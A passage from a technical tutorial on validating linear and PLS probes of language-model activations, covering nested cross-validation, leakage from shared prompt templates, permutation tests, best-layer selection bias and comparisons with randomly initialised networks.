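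Baumann and Baumann found the same bias in simulations where they knew the true prediction error. Selection made the inner-loop error too low, while the outer-loop error converged on the true value as the test sets grew.

### Rules for the number of components

The simplest rule is to choose the number of components with the lowest inner-loop error. This is the default in the statistics package SAS, but its *Cross Validation* page notes that models with fewer components are often only slightly worse. Two common rules therefore favour smaller models.

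The one-standard-error rule takes the smallest model whose error is within one standard error of the minimum. Another rule uses a randomization test that Hilko van der Voet published in 1994. According to RDocumentation's *selectNcomp* page, the PLS package for R takes the model with the lowest error as a reference and compares each smaller model with it. For every example, it subtracts the reference model's squared error from the smaller model's. If the two models are equally good, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the software flips the signs at random 999 times and records how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. It then returns the smallest model that is not significantly worse than the reference, with a default cutoff of 0.01.

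On the eight statements, the lowest-error rule picks two components, with a mean squared error of 0.85. The standard error across the four folds is 0.17, so the one-standard-error rule accepts any model with an error up to 1.03. That includes the one-component model, with an error of 1.02, and a model with no components, which always predicts the average and has an error of exactly 1. The randomization test doesn't distinguish one component from two either, because 81 of the 256 possible sign patterns give a difference at least as large as the observed one (p = 0.32). Eight statements are too few to show that either component helps.

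Lee, Liong and Jemain found that very few of the 68 articles they reviewed made clear how the number of components had been chosen. Any rule for choosing that number has to be applied inside the inner loop, because otherwise the choice biases the outer error estimate.

### Why a component costs more than one degree of freedom

An information criterion can replace the inner loop. It adds a penalty proportional to the model's degrees of freedom to the training error, so the researcher needs to know how many degrees of freedom a PLS component uses.

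A component whose direction was fixed in advance would use one degree of freedom, for the slope that turns scores into predicted labels. In PLS, a small increase in one example's label changes the slope and also turns the direction towards that example's activation, and both changes count towards the degrees of freedom.

Krämer and Sugiyama derived an exact formula for one component, including the intercept:

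DoF = 3 + (sᵀs / sᵀSs) × (tr(S) − 2 sᵀS²s / sᵀSs)

S is the correlation matrix of the columns of X, and s is the vector of their covariances with y. If all the columns are copies of one another, the formula gives 2, one for the slope and one for the intercept. If the d columns are uncorrelated, it gives d + 1, because the first PLS component is then the full least-squares fit. One component on 50 uncorrelated columns therefore uses as many degrees of freedom as an ordinary regression on all 50.

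Counting one degree of freedom per component leads to models that are too large. In a simulation with 50 training examples, Krämer and Sugiyama chose the number of components with an information criterion, using either this naive count or the correct degrees of freedom. The naive count led to more components. With 50 variables this did no harm, because the test error stayed flat as components were added. With 90 or more variables, the predictions became considerably worse. The correct count did about as well as tenfold cross-validation, which needs no formula for degrees of freedom and extends easily to choices such as the layer.

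### What an extra component means

Three PLS components do not amount to three concepts. The weights of the first m components span the same space as

Xᵀy, (XᵀX)Xᵀy, …, (XᵀX)ᵐ⁻¹Xᵀy

which mathematicians call a Krylov subspace. Ordinary least squares would use the direction (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. PLS never computes this inverse, but approximates it with a combination of powers of XᵀX, and each extra component adds one more power. When neurons are correlated, several powers may be necessary to reach a single direction.

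Lenartowicz and Plisiecki give an example with two variables that have variance 1 and a correlation of ½. The label is the first variable plus noise, so the direction that predicts it is (1, 0). PLS starts with the variables' covariances with the label, which are (1, ½) because the two variables are correlated. Multiplying this vector by the variables' covariance matrix gives (5/4, 1). The correct direction, (1, 0), is 8/3 of (1, ½) minus 4/3 of (5/4, 1), so PLS needs two components to find it even though the label depends on only one variable.

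The same thing happens with the eight statements. A true statement differs from its false partner only by a shift of (4, 0), yet the second component raised Q2 from −0.02 to 0.15 by cancelling some of the diagonal scatter unrelated to truth.

With unlimited data, the number of components needed is the number of distinct eigenvalues of the covariance matrix whose eigenvectors overlap with Xᵀy. This number depends on how the neurons vary together and is a poor guide to how many concepts make up the label. For example, if the neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a label that adds up three separate features needs only one component.

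Lenartowicz and Plisiecki also show the problem on real data. They predicted people's ratings of the pleasantness (valence) of English words from 300-dimensional word vectors. The held-out R² levels off after the second component, at 0.601, 0.619 and 0.625, so a rule that favours small models keeps two components. But with more than 13,000 words, the third and fourth components are still highly significant. Both results are correct, because the later components improve the predictions slightly and the sample is large enough to detect the improvement.

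Later components mostly correct the direction given by the first. In one simulation, the label depended on only one combination of the variables, yet the direction obtained from the first component alone had a cosine of about 0.69 with the least-squares direction. With ten components, the cosine was at least 0.98. In the real word ratings, an additional axis contrasted words such as "industrial" and "metal" with words such as "faithful" and "compassion". Lenartowicz and Plisiecki interpret this axis as an adjustment to the main one rather than as a second concept of technicality. Likewise, the seven components in the birth-year study need not represent seven different facts about a person.

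### Layers, tokens and penalties are settings too

A chemist usually has one spectrum per sample and only has to choose the number of components. A researcher studying a language model also chooses the layer, the token position, the penalty, and how to pool activations across tokens, such as by average or maximum. Reporting the best layer on the test set uses the same data to choose and to evaluate, which is the mistake of single cross-validation repeated with many more candidates.

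The bias is larger when the scores are noisier. With 100 test examples and no signal, accuracy has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the best of 12 independent layers would score about 58% on average. With 10,000 examples, the best layer would average about 50.8%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real bias is smaller.

Published measurements vary accordingly. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed twelve layers per model and found that taking the best-scoring layer, instead of choosing it on other folds, raised accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models of the brain's electrical activity, found an average inflation of 0.034 and a maximum of 0.191. The choice also changed the conclusion in 9 of 36 comparisons, where an intermediate layer appeared to beat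 the model's output when selected on test data but did worse than the output when selected on validation data.

Some recent work on language models avoids the problem. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) selects the layer and the penalty together inside each outer training fold. Its probes reach an outer-loop AUROC of 0.881 in predicting whether the model's code will pass its tests, against 0.657 for a baseline that uses only prompt length. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses nested cross-validation to choose the penalty for a probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 prompts.

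A separate test set can replace the outer loop of nested cross-validation. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) compares every combination of layer, pooling method and penalty by cross-validation, then tests the best one on 152 other code samples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* picks one of 32 layers using only the training data, then evaluates its probes on other data sets.

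### Prompts that share a template

Cross-validation requires held-out examples to be new. Researchers often produce hundreds of prompts by filling in a few dozen templates or by asking several questions about the same text. A random split then puts near-copies in both the training and held-out sets.

Suppose there are 40 templates with five prompts each, and we toss a coin once per template to label all five. No method can then predict the label of a new template better than chance. Suppose also that the template accounts for 10% of the variance of each activation, spread over 4,096 independent coordinates. In a random five-fold split, the training set contains on average about three other prompts from a held-out prompt's template, all with the same label as the held-out prompt. Their activations have systematically positive dot products with its activation, so they push its PLS score towards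 the correct label, much as its own label would if it were in the training set.

A random split gives a "held-out" accuracy of about 90%. Keeping each template within one fold lowers it to about 50%, the correct value. The inflation is smaller with an effective dimension of 100, but the random split still gives about 78% if the template accounts for half the variance, which is plausible for short prompts.

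*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that siblings from the same source item had inflated the results in its own earlier versions and in a previous paper on the same model. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a control comparison between two models fine-tuned on random splits of unrelated data, where a probe should have performed at chance. Its AUROC was close to 1 because averaging activations over short, templated responses had produced identical or nearly identical vectors, which ended up in both the training and the test folds.

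Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) uses pairs of examples with nearly the same text and opposite labels. When a random split separates a pair, the example in the training set pulls the prediction for the held-out one towards the wrong label. Held-out accuracy at one layer was 0.244, well below chance, and rose to 0.56 when pairs stayed together. Using the leaky scores to choose a layer would have meant relying on an artifact of the split.

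The remedy is to assign whole groups to folds, in both the inner and the outer loop. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) builds sentences from 340 contexts, in versions that differ only in a marker such as "man" or "woman". It keeps all versions of a context in the same fold, so pairs are never split. Chemists have a similar rule that repeated measurements of one sample must stay together.

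Grouping does not always change the result. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested probes that detect errors planted in a model's reasoning, first with ordinary folds and then with all variants of a problem in one fold. The AUROCs agreed to within 0.003 for all five models. Only running the grouped version could show this, and it takes no more compute than the ordinary one.

The right way to group examples depends on the claim. If a probe is supposed to detect deception on any topic, holding out templates is not enough, and all examples on a topic should go on the same side of the split. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* goes further by training on four types of error and testing on the fifth.

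### Leave-one-out and the case for an external test set

Leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one example at a time, is a poor way to choose the number of components. It was the most common form of cross-validation in Lee, Liong and Jemain's review, and it appeals to researchers with few samples because each model is fitted to all but one of them.

*Overoptimism in cross-validation when using partial least squares-discriminant analysis for omics data* (Rodríguez-Pérez, Fernández and Marco, 2018) compared five validation schemes on random labels, where the true accuracy is 50%. Each scheme was used both to choose the number of components and to estimate the accuracy, as in single cross-validation. All five overestimated the accuracy, and leave-one-out had the largest overall error. The bootstrap, which draws a training set at random with replacement, tests on the examples left out,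 and repeats this many times, performed best.

The optimism peaked when the number of variables was one less than the number of training examples. With 50 examples and fourfold cross-validation, the average accuracy on random labels reached 67% at the peak, or 70% if the variables were strongly correlated. With 18 examples, some individual runs exceeded 90%. Anyone who reduces activations to principal components before running PLS should therefore avoid keeping about as many components as training examples.

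The researchers then predicted the outcome of breast cancer from the activity of 70 genes, using 71 training patients to reproduce the worst case. Leave-one-out gave an estimated accuracy of 69.1%, but the models it selected were right for only 60.1% of new patients. The bootstrap gave an estimate of 65.5%, and the models it selected were right for 64.6% of new patients. Leave-one-out therefore overestimated accuracy by more and selected worse models.

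Baumann and Baumann saw a similar effect inside double cross-validation. When they predicted the solubility of molecules, holding out 80% of the examples in the inner loop gave the best models, and tenfold cross-validation gave the worst because it overfitted. When the inner training sets are small, overly complex models predict the held-out examples noticeably worse. The best proportion will vary between data sets, but five inner folds are a safer default than leave-one-out, and larger held-out portions are worth trying.

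Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues recommend external validation, which tests the model on examples not used to build or choose it. They count the outer loop of double cross-validation as external validation. Lee, Liong and Jemain would use cross-validation for small data sets and a separate test set for large ones, especially those with more than 1,000 samples. An accuracy of 60% measured on 100 test examples has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a small separate test set can be less informative than double cross-validation on all the data.

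Chemists often lack the samples for both an outer loop and an external test set, but a researcher studying a language model can usually write or collect more prompts. A good external set comes from a different source, with other templates, topics and authors, because the outer loop only estimates performance on examples like those already collected. The researcher should use the external set only once, because changing the layer after seeing the score and then testing again uses the set to choose the model, as the inner loop does.

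## Testing the fit against shuffled labels

In the metabolomics study that predicted sex from urine spectra, double cross-validation gave an average of 3.35 errors out of 23. Guessing would average 11.5 errors, but some sets of guesses would do much better by chance. A permutation test measures how often the same analysis would do as well if the labels carried no information.

### The procedure

1. Choose a statistic, such as the outer-loop Q2 or AUROC, before looking at any results.
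2. Compute it with the real labels.
3. Shuffle the labels among the examples and leave the activations where they are.
4. Rerun every step that used the labels, including any choice of neurons, layer or number of components, and compute the statistic again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 B times. Count the shuffles in which the statistic is at least as good as the real one, and call that number b.
6. Report p = (b + 1) / (B + 1).

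If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real labelling is just another random arrangement, so its statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values. It therefore lands in the best 5% only 5% of the time. The formula adds 1 to the numerator and denominator to count the real labelling. Otherwise p could be 0, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

With B shuffles, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so reaching p = 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffles. More shuffles give a more precise estimate. Even with 1,000, an estimate near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.007. The metabolomics researchers shuffled their labels 2,000 times, and no shuffle averaged as few errors as the true labels, which averaged 3.35. That gives p = 1/2,001, or about 0.0005.

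The two-neuron example has only eight statements, so we can try all 70 ways of labelling four of them true. We measure the fit by the covariance between the first PLS component's scores and the labels, which is 2.00 for the real labels. Sixteen of the 70 labellings, including the real one, give a covariance of at least 2.00, so p = 16/70, or about 0.23.

That covariance is computed on the same examples used for the fit. This is acceptable here because chance fit inflates the real and shuffled values alike. But when the data has many columns relative to examples, shuffled labels can fit almost as well as the real ones. If CCA has at least as many columns as examples, the correlation is 1 for the real labels and for every shuffle, so p is always 1. Computing the statistic on held-out examples avoids this problem.

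### Pairs and groups

The argument about ranks requires exchangeable labels, meaning that every rearrangement used in the test was as likely as the real one. This holds if the examples are drawn independently from the same source and the labels are unrelated to the activations. It often fails when a researcher has written the prompts in pairs or groups.

The eight statements form four pairs, each with one true and one false statement by design, so the shuffle should swap labels only within pairs. That leaves 16 labellings. Only the real one and its complete reversal reach a covariance of 2.00, so p = 2/16, or 0.125. This is lower than 0.23 because swapping within pairs keeps the differences between pairs out of the comparison. It is also the lowest p-value four pairs can give, since reversing every label never changes the covariance. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six pairs.

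Groups that share a label cause a more dangerous error. In the earlier example of 40 templates with coin-toss labels, suppose that cross-validation keeps whole templates together and the probe gives the same answer to all five prompts from a template. Its accuracy then varies like the accuracy of 40 guesses, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Shuffling the labels of the 200 prompts individually gives an estimate of only 3.5 points, so a test that should reject 5% of the time would reject about 23% of the time. Shuffling labels between whole templates corrects this.

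Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, show how large the error can be with real activations. They took 100 exam questions from each of 16 subjects and labelled eight subjects "knowledge" and eight "reasoning". As a control, they split the subjects alphabetically, which should be unrelated to how a model represents the questions. They scored probes by macro-F1, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0.5 for guessing between two classes of equal size.

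On the alphabetical split, a probe on the language model OLMo scored 0.802 when questions from every subject appeared in both the training and test sets. None of 9,999 shuffles of the individual questions' labels scored as high, so p was 0.0001. When the researchers held out whole subjects and shuffled labels between whole subjects, the score fell to 0.574 and p rose to 0.228. The first probe had learned to recognise the subjects. All questions in a subject share the same label, so there are only 16 independent units, however many questions each subject contributes.

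### Why a fixed Q2 threshold means little

In the urine study, the Q2 values for shuffled labels were centred near −0.5, and 6% of them were above zero. The real labels gave a Q2 of 0.5, which none of the 2,000 shuffles exceeded.

It may seem odd that the centre is so far below zero. If predictions carry no information about the labels but have the same average, their squared error is the variance of the labels plus the variance of the predictions. Therefore

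Q2 ≈ −Var(ŷ) / Var(y)

A centre of −0.5 means that the uninformative predictions had about half as much variance as the labels. An uninformative model is only expected to score zero if it always predicts the average, and PLS rarely does that because it fits the noise. A score of zero was therefore unusually high for shuffled labels in this study.

The null distribution of Q2 depends on the number of components and examples. Adding components usually makes chance predictions vary more and lowers the centre of the distribution, while adding examples moves the centre towards zero and narrows the spread. With 10,000 independent examples, a held-out correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.01 under the null. A Q2 of 0.01 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.1, so it would be strong evidence of a relation despite explaining only 1% of the variance. A rule such as "accept the model if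 Q2 exceeds 0.5" therefore can't replace the test, because researchers need p to judge whether a relation exists, even if they use Q2 to judge how useful it is.

### Leaving a step out of the shuffle

Step 4 of the procedure is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose a researcher selects the neurons that correlate best with the labels, then shuffles the labels and reruns only the PLS fit. The selected neurons match the real labels partly by chance, including the labels of the held-out examples. They have no such match with the shuffled labels, so only the real statistic is inflated.

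In the earlier example with 200 coin-toss labels and 4,096 independent neurons, selecting 50 neurons in advance gave a held-out accuracy of almost 90%. Shuffling the labels after the selection would produce a null distribution centred near 50%, so that accuracy would look highly significant even though the labels were random.

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki measured the error on word vectors with permuted pleasantness ratings. Their analysis kept the 10% of columns that correlated best with the ratings and took the leading principal component of those columns. A permutation test of Q2 at the 5% level rejected 99.6% of the null data sets at one sample size and 92% at the other when they selected these columns once, using all the data. The test rejected 4.9% at both sample sizes when they repeated the selection inside every training fold of every shuffle.

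In chemometrics, Kuligowski, Pérez Guaita and colleagues (2013) introduced a permutation test for PLS-DA that repeats the variable selection each time the labels are shuffled. The test is meant for cases where no external validation set is available.

In 2017, Drysdale and colleagues reported four subtypes of depression, which they found partly by using CCA to relate patients' symptoms to connectivity in their brain scans. Before running CCA, they kept only the connections that correlated with symptoms, and their significance test did not account for this selection. In 2019, Dinga and colleagues repeated the procedure on 187 other patients with depression or anxiety. They also found very high canonical correlations, but these were not significant in a permutation test that repeated the selection after each shuffle.

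High correlations are unsurprising in such an analysis. With 150 connections and 17 symptom scores for 187 people, the largest canonical correlation between two unrelated tables is about 0.99, even if the connections weren't selected for their correlation with the symptoms. Dinga and colleagues showed that the procedure produces very high correlations that are no evidence of a relation, but they studied different patients, so they didn't prove that the original directions were due to chance.

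### The best of many layers

Choosing a layer is also a selection step. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four language models to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. They trained a probe at every second layer of each model, using only text written in a textbook style. They then tested each probe on four styles, from textbook prose to clinical notes, and reported the highest AUROC across layers for each of the 16 combinations of model and style.

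They shuffled the training labels and retrained the probes. The AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. But a result taken from the best layer should instead be compared with the best layer under shuffled labels, where the AUROC averaged 0.56 over the 16 combinations and reached 0.622 in one of them.

Chance alone can produce values like these. With 200 test examples, half of them correct answers, an uninformative probe's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.04. The best of 16 independent layers would average about 0.57. If a researcher sets the 5% threshold for a single layer, at about 0.567, the probability that at least one of 16 uninformative layers passes is

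1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 0.56

The remedy is to make the maximum over layers the statistic. Let A₁, …, A_L be the AUROCs at the L layers. Then

T = max(A₁, …, A_L)

For each shuffle, the researcher gives every layer the same shuffled labels, refits all the probes and records the largest AUROC across layers. If the threshold is the 95th percentile of these maxima, the probability that at least one uninformative layer passes is about 5%. For 16 independent layers and 200 test examples, the threshold is about 0.61, so a best-layer AUROC of 0.60 would not be significant.

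Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their maximum score on shuffled labels is smaller than it would be if the layers were independent. Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves this similarity and gives the right threshold. Dividing the 5% level by the number of layers would also control false positives, but it would miss more real effects. If the researcher chooses the layer in the inner loop of double cross-validation, the outer-loop score can be the statistic instead, provided each shuffle repeats the inner loop.

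Most of the medical probes would probably pass such a test, since their AUROCs with the real labels average 0.71 to 0.77 depending on the style. The probes for clinical notes are less certain to pass. On held-out questions in that style, the four models' best-layer AUROCs were between 0.61 and 0.68, and one shuffled-label probe also reached 0.61. Mishra and colleagues give no p-value, so a full set of shuffles would be needed to find out.

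Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad chose the best layer again and refitted the probe for each of the 12,870 ways to divide 16 subjects into two groups of eight. With the real knowledge/reasoning labels, the probes scored about 0.8 in all five models, and p was at most 0.0042.

They also tested a second statistic, which compares the distance between the class averages with the spread inside the classes and takes the maximum over layers. Its p-values ranged from 0.0008 to 0.072, and only three of the five models passed their threshold of 0.01. Different statistics can thus lead to different conclusions about the same activations. A researcher who tries several and reports the smallest p-value adds another selection step.

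### Cheaper tests for one PLS component

A permutation test of Q2 with 1,000 shuffles and five folds needs about 5,000 fits, and choosing settings in an inner loop multiplies that number. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki propose two tests for a single PLS component that take less computation.

Both start by randomly splitting the examples in half J times, typically 50. For each split, the researcher fits the component on one half, predicts the labels of the other half and computes the correlation r between predictions and labels. The Fisher transformation, z = arctanh(r), makes the distribution of these correlations closer to normal.

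An ordinary t-test on the 50 values of z would treat them as independent, although every split reuses the same examples. In Lenartowicz and Plisiecki's simulations, this test rejected between 27% and 40% of null data sets. They use a correction that Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio published in 2003:

t = z̄ / (S √(1/J + n₂/n₁))

Here z̄ and S are the mean and standard deviation of the z values, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of training and test examples in each split.

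The extra term comes from the correlation between splits. If each z has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, their mean has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J). The observed S² estimates only σ²(1 − ρ), because variation shared by all the splits doesn't show up as a difference between them. Dividing the first expression by the second gives

1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)

Nadeau and Bengio assume that ρ equals the fraction of examples in the test set, so the last term becomes n₂/n₁. With 50 splits into equal halves, the correction makes the standard error about seven times larger.

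The assumed ρ is only an approximation. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki recommend the t-test when there are at least 25 examples and the stable rank of the activations is at least 3. The stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance of the first principal component, after scaling every column to the same variance, so the rule excludes data in which one component holds more than a third of the variance. Among the simulated and real designs that met both conditions, the test rejected between 3.5% and 5.4% of null data sets at the 5% level.

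When one direction holds nearly all the variance, PLS can only return that direction with a plus or minus sign. The held-out correlation is then positive if the two halves of the data give the same sign and negative otherwise. The t statistic therefore has the wrong distribution, and adjusting its standard error can't fix that. The gasoline spectra, with a stable rank of 1.39, don't meet the rule. Even for data that do, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki advise against relying on the t-test at the 1% level.

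Their second test is an exact permutation test, which needs neither condition. It keeps the 50 splits fixed, uses z̄ as the statistic and gives every split the same shuffled labels. It also needs no refitting. The weights from the training half are proportional to X₁ᵀy₁, so the scores of the test half are proportional to

X₂X₁ᵀy₁

X₁ and X₂ are the activations in the two halves, and y₁ holds the training labels. A shuffle changes y₁ but not X₁ or X₂, so the researcher can put all the shuffled copies of y₁ in one matrix as columns and compute the scores for every shuffle with two matrix multiplications per split.

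Lenartowicz and Plisiecki timed the three tests on word vectors with 300 columns, using 1,000 shuffles for both permutation tests:

| Number of words | Corrected t-test | Exact permutation test | Permutation test of Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.03 s | 0.28 s | 3.8 s |
| 13,365 | 3.2 s | 24 s | 388 s |

The exact test's running time gets closer to the t-test's as the number of columns grows. With 200 examples and 20,000 columns, it takes only 1.15 times as long. It was also more sensitive than the permutation test of Q2. In one comparison with 40 words, it detected a real relation in 46% of samples, while the Q2 test detected it in 34%.

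The shortcut works for any method whose direction is a linear function of the labels, which includes least-squares probes with a fixed ridge penalty. A logistic probe needs a new fit for every shuffle, and so does any analysis that uses the labels to select neurons or layers. The exact test also assumes independent examples, so prompts that share a template need the grouped splits and shuffles described above. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki did not try either test on a language model's internal activations.

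### Testing later components

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki test the components in the order PLS extracts them, starting with the first, and stop when one is not significant. This procedure needs no further correction for the number of components. Any false rejection requires rejecting the first true null hypothesis tested, so if each test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis, the chance of making any false rejection is also at most 5%.

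Later components are harder to test validly. After the first component, PLS continues with the label residuals, which are no longer exchangeable. The fit leaves them with exactly zero correlation with the first component's scores, whereas shuffled residuals would generally correlate with those scores a little. In one simulation, ignoring this problem raised the rejection rate for an extra component from the nominal 5% to 5.9%. That error is small, but it could be larger in other cases.

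Lenartowicz and Plisiecki prove that a simpler design is valid. They split the data once and fit all the components on the training half. On the test half, they check whether each component's scores are related to what the earlier components left unexplained, and they compute the p-value by shuffling only the test half's residuals. In a single run on the pleasantness ratings of 13,365 words, the held-out correlations for the first five components were 0.74, 0.34, 0.21, 0.11 and 0.06, all significant. Trying several splits and reporting the best would invalidate the test.

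Researchers often test CCA between two tables by shuffling the rows of one table, rerunning CCA and comparing each canonical correlation with the one of the same rank from each shuffle. *Permutation inference for canonical correlation analysis* (Winkler et al., 2020) reports that this produces too many false positives for every canonical correlation after the first.

Suppose two tables share one strong pattern and are otherwise unrelated. The first canonical pair accounts for that pattern, so the second correlation is the largest CCA can find in the remaining noise. Shuffling destroys the shared pattern too, so the second correlation from a shuffle is the second largest in pure noise. The naive test therefore compares a largest value with second-largest values, which tend to be smaller. With two columns in each table and many examples, a nominal 5% test of the second correlation rejects about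 20% of the time.

Winkler and colleagues solve this by removing the first pair from both tables before testing the second. The researcher shuffles what is left, compares the largest remaining correlation with the largest from each shuffle, and repeats these steps for later pairs. Winkler and colleagues also found that regressing an unwanted variable, such as prompt length, out of the tables makes the rows dependent on one another, so a simple shuffle is invalid even for the first correlation. Their method converts the residuals to a smaller set of rows that are exchangeable again.

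### What a small p-value establishes

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the labels and activations are dependent in the population the examples came from, but not which property of the examples connects them. In the medical study, the language model that rewrote the answers tended to make correct ones longer, and a classifier given only the word count reached an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.77. Shuffling can't expose this problem because it breaks the link between labels and length along with every other link.

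It took a different comparison to show that length is not the whole explanation there. On the original exam answers, where word count was almost useless, the probes still averaged 0.653. The knowledge/reasoning probes raise the same doubt, since a classifier given only the prompt text did nearly as well as one given the activations.

A large p-value doesn't establish independence either. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad added artificial shifts between two arbitrary groups of subjects, along ten random directions at one layer, and tested a probe from which they had removed information about the prompt's wording. The test detected none of the ten shifts at a size of two standard deviations, and five of the ten at four standard deviations. With only 16 subjects, it could easily miss a real difference.

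A significant relation also does not mean that the model uses the information. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, studied how language models predict the next symbol in sequences generated by a hidden random process. They could decode relevant quantities from early layers, but interventions showed that later computation bypassed them.

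## Comparing the trained network with untrained networks and with its input

A film review that contains the word "awful" is probably negative. Almost any network will produce different activations for reviews with and without that word, so a probe can learn to predict sentiment from the activations. Its held-out accuracy will be higher than that of every probe trained on shuffled labels, because wording and sentiment are related. But the network may have learned nothing about sentiment, since a network with random weights could give a similar result.

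### How random weights pass information on

Suppose a weighted sum of word counts predicts sentiment well. Let c hold the counts for one review, with an entry for every word in the vocabulary, and let v hold the weights, so that the prediction is v·c. An untrained network assigns each word a random vector with d entries. We scale these vectors to length one and make them the columns of a matrix E. Adding up the vectors for all the words in the review gives the activation Ec. The review's score along the direction Ev is then

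(Ev)·(Ec) = vᵀEᵀEc ≈ v·c

because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, which makes EᵀE close to the identity matrix. The error is typically about ‖v‖‖c‖/√d. In the language model BERT, whose activations have 768 entries, that is about 4% of ‖v‖‖c‖. An error of this size can still swamp the signal in a long review with only a few telling words, so the information gets through imperfectly. In a transformer, the design behind BERT and most current language models, each layer adds its output to its input, so part of the sum can survive many layers of random weights.

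Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give a more general argument based on the theory of random features. A random feature ψ_ω(x) is a function of the input x whose parameters ω come from a random draw, like the output of an untrained neuron. Suppose the property z that we want to predict is a weighted average over all such features:

z(x) = E_ω[β(ω) ψ_ω(x)]

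A linear probe on d random features can replace this average with one over the features it has:

ẑ(x) = (1/d) Σᵢ β(ωᵢ) ψ_ωᵢ(x)

The terms are independent draws, so the expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K is the largest absolute value a feature can take and R² bounds the average of β². With K = 1, R = 3 and d = 768 features, for example, this bound is about 0.012. A linear readout from a wide enough random network can therefore approximate any such property to any desired accuracy.

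How wide the random network has to be depends on R. A simple, smooth function of the input, such as the position of a large object in a picture, may need only a small R, but the truth of a sentence could require an enormous R. The argument also shows only that a good readout exists, not that it can be found from a limited number of examples, so researchers have to measure how well random networks do at realistic widths.

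### Testing against 100 random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because standard analyses of the time did not correct for the number of locations tested, they flagged parts of the salmon's brain as predicting the emotions in the photographs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tests a BERT with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. Some principal components correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than guessing. A correction for multiple testing would remove the weak correlations, but it would not rule out a probe that predicts well because the words in the input already indicate the sentiment.

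The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with networks of the same architecture that have fresh random weights. Each network has its own probe, fitted in the same way. The p-value comes from the permutation formula, with random networks in place of shuffled labels.

With 1,000 review sentences and 100 random networks, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. The advantage over the random networks grew in later layers, so it might be significant in a larger sample. The second task was to predict each word's part of speech in 500 sentences. Only the middle layers remained significantly better than the random networks, and the effect sizes were much smaller than against a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech,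 but much of it is available from the words alone.

These tests treat each layer separately. With 100 random networks, p can't fall below 1/101, or 0.0099. Dividing the 5% level among BERT's 12 layers would require a p of at most 0.0042, so no layer could pass. Taking the maximum score over layers, as with shuffled labels, avoids this problem, provided each layer's score is first expressed in standard deviations from the random networks' average at that layer.

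The third experiment concerns a well-known claim that language models represent geography. The researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time they kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing. Passing them through random layers lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations.

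A gap of 25 standard deviations can be a small difference in R², because random networks with the same embeddings vary little. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the improvement as slight, but also concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond what the embeddings contain. The 25 standard deviations can't establish this by themselves, because they measure the distance from the random networks' R² of 0.38, and the embeddings reached 0.45. A trained layer with an R² of 0.42 could easily beat the random layers and still be worse than the embeddings. Researchers should therefore report how the trained network compares with both the random networks and the embeddings.

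The embeddings were themselves trained, so the 0.45 does not show that a place's location can be predicted from the spelling of its name. Testing that would require random embeddings as well.

### How much of the activation a concept accounts for

Probes can be equally accurate on a random network and a trained one even when the two are organized very differently. Kutluozen and colleagues call a network a "linear world model" of some factors, such as the positions of objects, if a linear function of those factors explains most of the variation in its activations. They propose three measures to distinguish such a network from one in which a probe can read the factors but the factors explain little of the variation.

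Reverse R² turns the probe around and predicts the activations from the factors:

R²_rev = 1 − Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

Here x̂ᵢ is the best linear prediction of activation xᵢ from the factors, and x̄ is the average activation. Suppose one neuron copies the truth label exactly and 767 other neurons with the same variance are unrelated to the label. The ordinary (forward) R² is then 1, but the reverse R² is only 1/768.

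Reverse R² has a ceiling, because r independent factors can account for at most r directions. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the principal components in descending order, the ceiling is

C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

Spectral concentration asks whether the factors line up with the leading principal components, whatever share of the variance those components hold:

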